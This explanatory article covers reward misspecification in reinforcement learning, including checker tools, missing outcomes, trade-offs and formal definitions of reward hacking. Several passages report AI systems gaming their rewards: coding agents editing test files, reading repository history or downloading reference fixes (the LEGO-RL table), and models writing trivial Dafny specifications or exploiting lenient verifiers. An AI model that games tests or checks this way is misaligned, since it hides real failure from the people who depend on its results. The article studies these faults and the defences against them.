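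Nineteen of the tool's 44 rules concern the reward itself, 13 concern training settings, and 4 concern the design of the neural network. The remaining 8 are advisory notes about problems the tool cannot detect.

The project links 24 rules to Lean-verified theorems, but the links differ in strength. For 13 rules, the Python check is a direct instance of the theorem. For 7, the theorem covers the core of the check, and the code adds discounting and thresholds. For the other 4, the theorem only shows why the problem matters, and the check itself is an unproven rule of thumb.

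The project also includes the Reward Failure Dataset, which has 213 entries from 134 papers. It covers documented failures, sound designs and cases that the tool is known to miss. The project page gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Even with those rates, an auditor would need to know who translated each published reward into a list and whether they knew about the failure at the time.

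False alarms are easy to construct. Given only a goal worth 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a limit of 500 steps, the tool reports a critical problem because an agent that never finds the goal loses 5 by surviving to the limit and would lose less by dying early. But those three numbers don't specify whether the agent can die. In a maze where only reaching the goal ends the episode early, it can't, so the alarm is false.

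The project's example defines each constant once and uses it in both the list and the code to keep them in agreement, which its documentation describes as "no duplication, no drift". The two share constants but not formulas, so the control cost in that example still differs between them. The author can mark a source as dependent on the state, but the list has no place for the formula. A compiler that generates the reward code from the list would avoid the disagreement, as long as the list could express the whole reward.

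The tool's documentation lists problems that the tool cannot catch, including agents that exploit errors in the physics simulator, policies that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, errors in learned reward models, and missing reward terms.

### Turning a preference into a check

The driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked contained no paying cycle and no dead rule. To catch that flaw, the author has to state the preference:

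```
parked:   no events for 500 steps
crashed:  any sequence that ends in collision
prefer:   parked over crashed
```

The checker then compares the lowest return of any parked episode with the highest return of any crash. It works backwards from the step limit, computing the highest and lowest totals still possible for each machine state and number of steps left. The repaired machine has 10 rules, so 500 steps take about 5,000 rule evaluations for each total.

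Parking returns −100. The best crash picks up the parcel on step 1 and collides on step 2, for a return of 1.8 − 20.2 = −18.4. Because this is higher than the return for parking, the checker rejects the reward. It can also calculate that the collision value must be below −101.6 for parking to be better. Without the pickup bonus, the threshold was −99.8. The checker recalculates the threshold every time an author adds a bonus, which the author is unlikely to do by hand.

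Passing this check does not ensure that the robot avoids risky deliveries. If the collision value is −102, a delivery takes 100 steps and a crash happens at step 50, after the pickup, then delivery returns −8, a crash −110 and parking −100. Trying and parking therefore have the same expected return when the probability of success is 10/102, or about 10%. The robot would set off even if nine attempts in ten ended in a crash. If the author declares that the robot should park unless success is at least 99.9% likely, the collision value has to be about −92,000.

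*HERALD* (2026) applies declared preferences to rewards for language models that search for sources and cite them. It tests the reward code on pairs of answers, one of which breaks a stated rule. If the answer that breaks the rule scores higher, the reward has a loophole, and the developers learn of it before training. For example, a correct final answer could score high enough to make up for a broken record of the searches behind it. The failure appeared with four models, and a broader, stricter reward still let some violations through. These tests work on any reward code, but they cover only the pairs that someone thought to try, whereas the check on a reward machine covers every sequence of events.

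*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) describes an algorithm that can also build a reward machine from preferences, by asking which of two event sequences is better. The algorithm needs a person or a test to confirm that the finished machine is right.

### The code that detects events

All the checks on a reward machine take events as given, but the labelling function that detects those events is still ordinary code. Suppose someone mistypes 0.05 as 0.5, so the function reports `dock` when the robot is within 0.5 m of the dock. The robot then collects the docking reward for stopping half a metre short. The machine is correct, every reward is reachable and no cycle yields reward, so the flaw is *not caught*. SPECTRL has the same weakness, since its users can define a basic condition with any function of the state.

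*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives an example in which an agent has to take coffee to an office. An inaccurate labelling function detects the office one step too early, so the rewards differ from the true ones even though the reward machine encodes the task correctly.

With the right declarations, types and variable labels can still catch errors in the labelling function's code, such as a threshold in centimetres or a use of the dock's hidden position. Reading the dock switch avoids the distance calculation.

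### Questions about what the robot will do

A reward machine describes which events earn reward, but not how easily the robot can cause them. The pickup-and-drop cycle earns a reward of 1.6 only if the robot can complete it in two steps, or 0.2 seconds. If its gripper needs 2 seconds, each cycle loses 2, and delivering the parcel is better. The warning about circling is a false alarm for a robot on a one-way rail, because it cannot circle.

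The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows why a checker generally cannot establish that raising the coded reward will never lower the true one. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two reward functions is constant. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, non-trivial pairs of reward functions with this property always exist, but identifying them requires knowing what each policy would do in the environment.

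For small tasks, a checker can use value iteration to find the best policy before training. For example, dividing a 10 m by 10 m room into 10 cm squares and the robot's heading into 36 directions gives 360,000 combinations of square and heading. Multiplying by the repaired machine's three non-terminal states gives 1,080,000 states, which is few enough for value iteration. However, the result holds for a robot that moves in 10 cm jumps, and the real robot may find a shortcut between the squares.

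## Recognizing flaws that no language restriction catches

After the repairs from earlier sections, the delivery robot's reward could look like this:

```
time:        -0.2 per step
docked:      terminal,   value 10
collision:   terminal,   value -100
step_limit:  truncation
```

This reward passes all the checks. Its units agree, its terms have limits, every way an episode can end has an entry, and no cycle of events earns reward. A robot that waits for all 500 steps gets −100, slightly better than the −100.2 it gets for crashing on the first step. The reward is right if the parcel is a bag of gravel but wrong if it is a box of glasses, because the robot gets 10 even if it delivers them broken.

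No check of the text can accept the reward for gravel and reject the same reward for glasses. To test any suspected flaw, the auditor writes a corrected reward and puts both versions through every check, with true declarations. If both pass, but the original ranks some pair of episodes in the opposite order from the people who want the task done, the restriction cannot separate the flawed reward from the corrected one. A declared preference for intact glasses would catch the flaw in the glasses case, but an author who thought of declaring it could as easily have put it in the reward.

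### Missing outcomes

Suppose the careful route to the dock takes 100 steps, while a shortcut over a door sill takes 80 but breaks the glasses. The return is −20 + 10 = −10 for the careful route and −16 + 10 = −6 for the shortcut, so the robot learns to take the shortcut.

A finite description can have the same gap. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent carries coffee to an office past decorations that break if it steps on them. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and ends the episode with no reward if a decoration breaks. If the machine left out the event for breaking a decoration, every reward in it would still be reachable and no cycle would give reward, but the agent would have no reason to avoid the decorations.

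Leaving something out of a reward is not always harmful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A coded reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two combinations. A reward that counts only the attic can reverse it, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing that remains. Omitting the broken glasses fails this test because they matter far more than the 20 steps the shortcut saves.

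To find a missing outcome, an auditor has to start from the task instead of the code. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that lets non-experts do this. Users start from a plain-language description of the task, reduce its objectives to the fundamental ones, and derive measurable outcomes for each. An algorithm then uses a cause-and-effect diagram to choose a low-cost subset of these outcomes as reward terms, and the users' preferences between episodes determine the weights. For the delivery robot, a fundamental objective might be that the customer can use what is in the box, which leads directly to counting broken items, but someone still has to recognise that objective.

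### Misjudged trade-offs

Suppose the author hears about the broken glasses and adds a separate ending for them:

```
docked_broken:  terminal,   value 0
```

The shortcut now returns −16, so the robot takes the careful route. If someone leaves a trolley that blocks that route, the robot can wait until the step limit and score −100, or take the shortcut and score −16. It takes the shortcut and breaks the glasses. The owner would rather it waited, because a person could then carry the box the last few metres. Waiting would score higher only if the new ending had a value below −84.

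Both 0 and −85 have the correct unit and lie within any sensible limits. Choosing between them requires judging how bad broken glasses are compared with a late delivery, and the language has no information about that. The driving rewards that penalized crashes too little had the same kind of flaw.

Small differences in value can decide whether a simplified reward is safe. In another version of the cleaning example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the code gives 1 for each. With these values, the code never reverses the owner's ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom together, while the code gives more reward for the attic and bedroom.

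### A score that departs from the goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the CoastRunners agent came to circle instead of racing. Most people understand the goal of this boat-racing game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

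The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

A loop check would flag the reappearing targets if the author had declared that they reappear and that the task is to finish. It could not determine whether circling earns more reward than racing, which depends on how close together the targets are and how fast they return. It would also miss the underlying mistake of using points to measure racing. If each target gave points only once, no loop would keep earning reward and the check would pass, but a boat could still spend the whole race collecting targets in side channels. The reward also leaves out fires and collisions, and a loop check does not detect missing outcomes.

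Such a score can look sound early in training. A boat that can barely steer may hit more targets by getting further along the course, so points and progress rise together until the agent finds a better source of points. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward first rose with the coded one and then suddenly collapsed. They also cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect rewards for several environments and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

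### Faults outside the reward's text

Sometimes training goes wrong even though the reward code needs no correction. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so well that it broke the simulator. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which caused the learned model that scored it to give the wrong score.

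Coding agents provide figures for how often such faults occur. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a language model to fix problems in software repositories. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed a set of tests and 0 otherwise, which any restricted language could express. During development, the team found six ways in which this reward could fail to reflect real success:

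| Fault | Incidence before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history, which can reveal the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access with a firewall the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
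| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything the grader needs |
| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Stop and report the failure instead of giving 0 |

A language could reject a reward that runs files the agent is allowed to change, if someone has labelled those files. This rule would catch the edited tests, but not an agent that copies the fix from the repository's history, because the program does pass its tests. The rule would also miss the grader that applies the reference fix, because the fault is in the grader's own steps.

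Faults in the environment can also look like bad learning. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, and the team traced the drop to a failure in task setup. They caution that their defences cover the faults they observed and may not stop others.

Engineers can look for faulty graders before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests graders by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs. Its targets include graders that run only the tests the model can see and graders that accept printed output as evidence that code works.

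### When raising the coded reward can lower the true one

Skalse and colleagues, whose paper also appeared under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give an exact definition of a reward that is safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected return under the coded reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

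J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The coded reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π′ to π raises the coded return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction (formally, a set that contains an open set). On such a set, the rewards in an unhackable pair must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies, including random ones, meets this condition. The set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best also meets it, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

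A coded reward that never reverses the true ranking of policies with fixed outcomes can still reverse it when random policies are included. Suppose a parcel of books is worth 10 if it arrives intact, 5 if it arrives scuffed and 0 if it never arrives, but the code gives 10 for any delivery and 0 otherwise. If a delivery robot has only three policies, one that always produces each outcome, the code never reverses their true ranking. Now add a policy that delivers the books intact 80% of the time and otherwise fails to deliver. Its expected return is 8 under both rewards. Switching from this policy to the one that always delivers scuffed books raises the coded return from 8 to 10 but lowers the true return from 8 to 5.

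The general proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on the reward for each state and action is the policy's expected number of visits to that pair, discounted over time. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some change in these weights raises one return and lowers the other. A set of policies with room to vary in every direction always includes two policies that differ by such a change.

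The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that its definition of hackability is also very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find the worse policy. A dishwashing robot's reward could count as hackable because solving climate change instead of washing dishes would earn little coded reward, even if that were the better outcome. The researchers stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking.

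*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition based on a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. A coded reward is hackable only if it is correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the best policy for the coded reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a method for repairing rewards with people's preferences rules out this kind of hacking.

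Under either definition, a checker that reads only the coded reward cannot decide whether it is hackable, because that also depends on the true reward. Any coded reward that gives some policies a higher return than others is hackable with respect to some true reward, such as the exact opposite of the coded one.

### Whether a more precise language helps

Researchers who design reward languages differ on how much precision helps. Donnelly and colleagues say that RML allows more precise task definitions, which help reduce misspecification caused by underspecified objectives. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that designers may forget to penalise side effects and that agents may find unintended ways to earn reward. They say reward machines in general do not solve this problem, although they may make tasks with several stages easier to specify. They also cite a 2017 argument by Hadfield-Menell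 and colleagues that a hand-written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted.

The two positions are partly about different mistakes. An author may know that the agent must visit B, then C, then D a given number of times, but have no way to express this in a reward that depends only on the current state. A more expressive language solves that problem, but it does not help an author who has forgotten about the glasses.

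Donnelly and colleagues' experiments do not test their claim about misspecification. They wrote the specifications themselves and measured whether agents learned to satisfy them, so a specification of the wrong task could have produced equally good results. They leave safety-testing environments to future work. For now, the evidence supports only the more modest position of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

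### Models that learn to satisfy the checker

A model in training can also learn to exploit formal checks. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The specification consists of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs and rewarded specifications that the verifier could prove. The share of specifications that passed rose sharply, but their quality kept falling because the models had learned to leave out statements that were hard to prove and write trivial ones instead.

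The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. To earn it, a specification had to allow every input the reference allowed and guarantee at least as much about the output. The added reward slightly reduced the share of specifications that passed but greatly improved their quality.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains why the verifier alone cannot prevent weak specifications. A postcondition of "true" holds for every program, so the verifier always accepts it. A less obvious example is a postcondition for a program that finds the largest number in a list, requiring only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. The program satisfies this postcondition, but so would a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

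SpecRL runs the program, replaces its outputs with wrong ones, and rewards a specification for the share of wrong outputs it rules out. In an example with four wrong outputs, the weak specification rules out one. A stronger specification, which also requires the result to be in the list, rules out three. SpecRL gives this reward only to specifications that compile and pass the verifier.

Models can also exploit weak specifications that someone else wrote. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs that met given specifications. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan removed the underspecified and exploitable tasks and let the models revise their answers after feedback from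 the verifier. On the refined tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage more directly by training a model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier also scores every output. With one lenient verifier, the model earned less true reward in every replication run than a control model trained on the exact score, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

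A restricted reward language could have the same problem if a language model wrote the declarations and developers kept whatever the checker accepted. The model could declare the delivery an ongoing task, which would silence the warning about hovering beside the dock, or declare limits so wide that no term could exceed them. It is therefore safer for someone else to write the declarations, as with the signs of reward terms. Even a complete specification of a program describes only what the program does. Huang and colleagues note that their measure of completeness does not capture intentions missing from the code.

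### Comparing episodes with people's judgments

An auditor can look for misjudged intent by asking people to rank recorded episodes, then comparing their ranking with the returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of states and actions in an episode.) Among the pairs of episodes that a person has compared, P is the number that the reward ranks the same way and Q the number that it ranks the opposite way. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's judgment. The coefficient is

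(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

It ranges from −1, when every ranking is reversed, to 1, when they all agree.

The table compares three versions of the delivery robot's reward on four episodes, which are listed from best to worst in the owner's judgment. The versions differ only in the value of delivering broken glasses.

| Episode | Value 10 (original) | Value 0 | Value −85 |
|---|---|---|---|
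| Careful delivery, 100 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Waiting for 500 steps | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Shortcut with broken glasses, 80 steps | −6 | −16 | −101 |
| Collision at step 50 | −110 | −110 | −110 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.33** | **0.67** | **1** |

The original reward reverses two of the six pairs, so its coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The only difference it records between the careful delivery and the shortcut is that the shortcut is faster, so no time penalty could make it rank the careful delivery higher. If changing the weights cannot fix a reversed pair, the reward is probably missing an outcome.

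A coefficient of 1 guarantees agreement only on the episodes in the sample. Under the last version, crashing on the first step returns −100.2, which is higher than the −101 for delivering broken glasses. If the owner considers every crash worse than broken glasses, the reward still ranks these two outcomes in the wrong order.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on a version of the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues used. Participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the plot added.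 Of the participants, 82% found the information in these two conditions the most useful.

The study was small. The ranking came from the task's known measure of success, so it lacked the errors and inconsistencies of a real person's judgments. Participants also only had to choose between finished rewards.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not. Muslimani, Du and colleagues assumed that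 the eight terms were enough to describe the task, so they did not test whether the coefficient helps designers notice a missing outcome.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In the food-and-water grid, coefficients based on 12 episodes closely matched those based on 1,200. For the racing game Gran Turismo, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted preferences between trained agents only once the set of comparisons was large enough. Its main experiments collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

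The episodes also have to include the behaviour that matters. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. For the delivery robot, the sample would have to include a delivery with broken glasses, and someone would have to open the box before the owner ranked that delivery.

People can also judge behaviour that first appears during training. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. For rewards learned from people's judgments, Skalse and colleagues recommend training the policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment.
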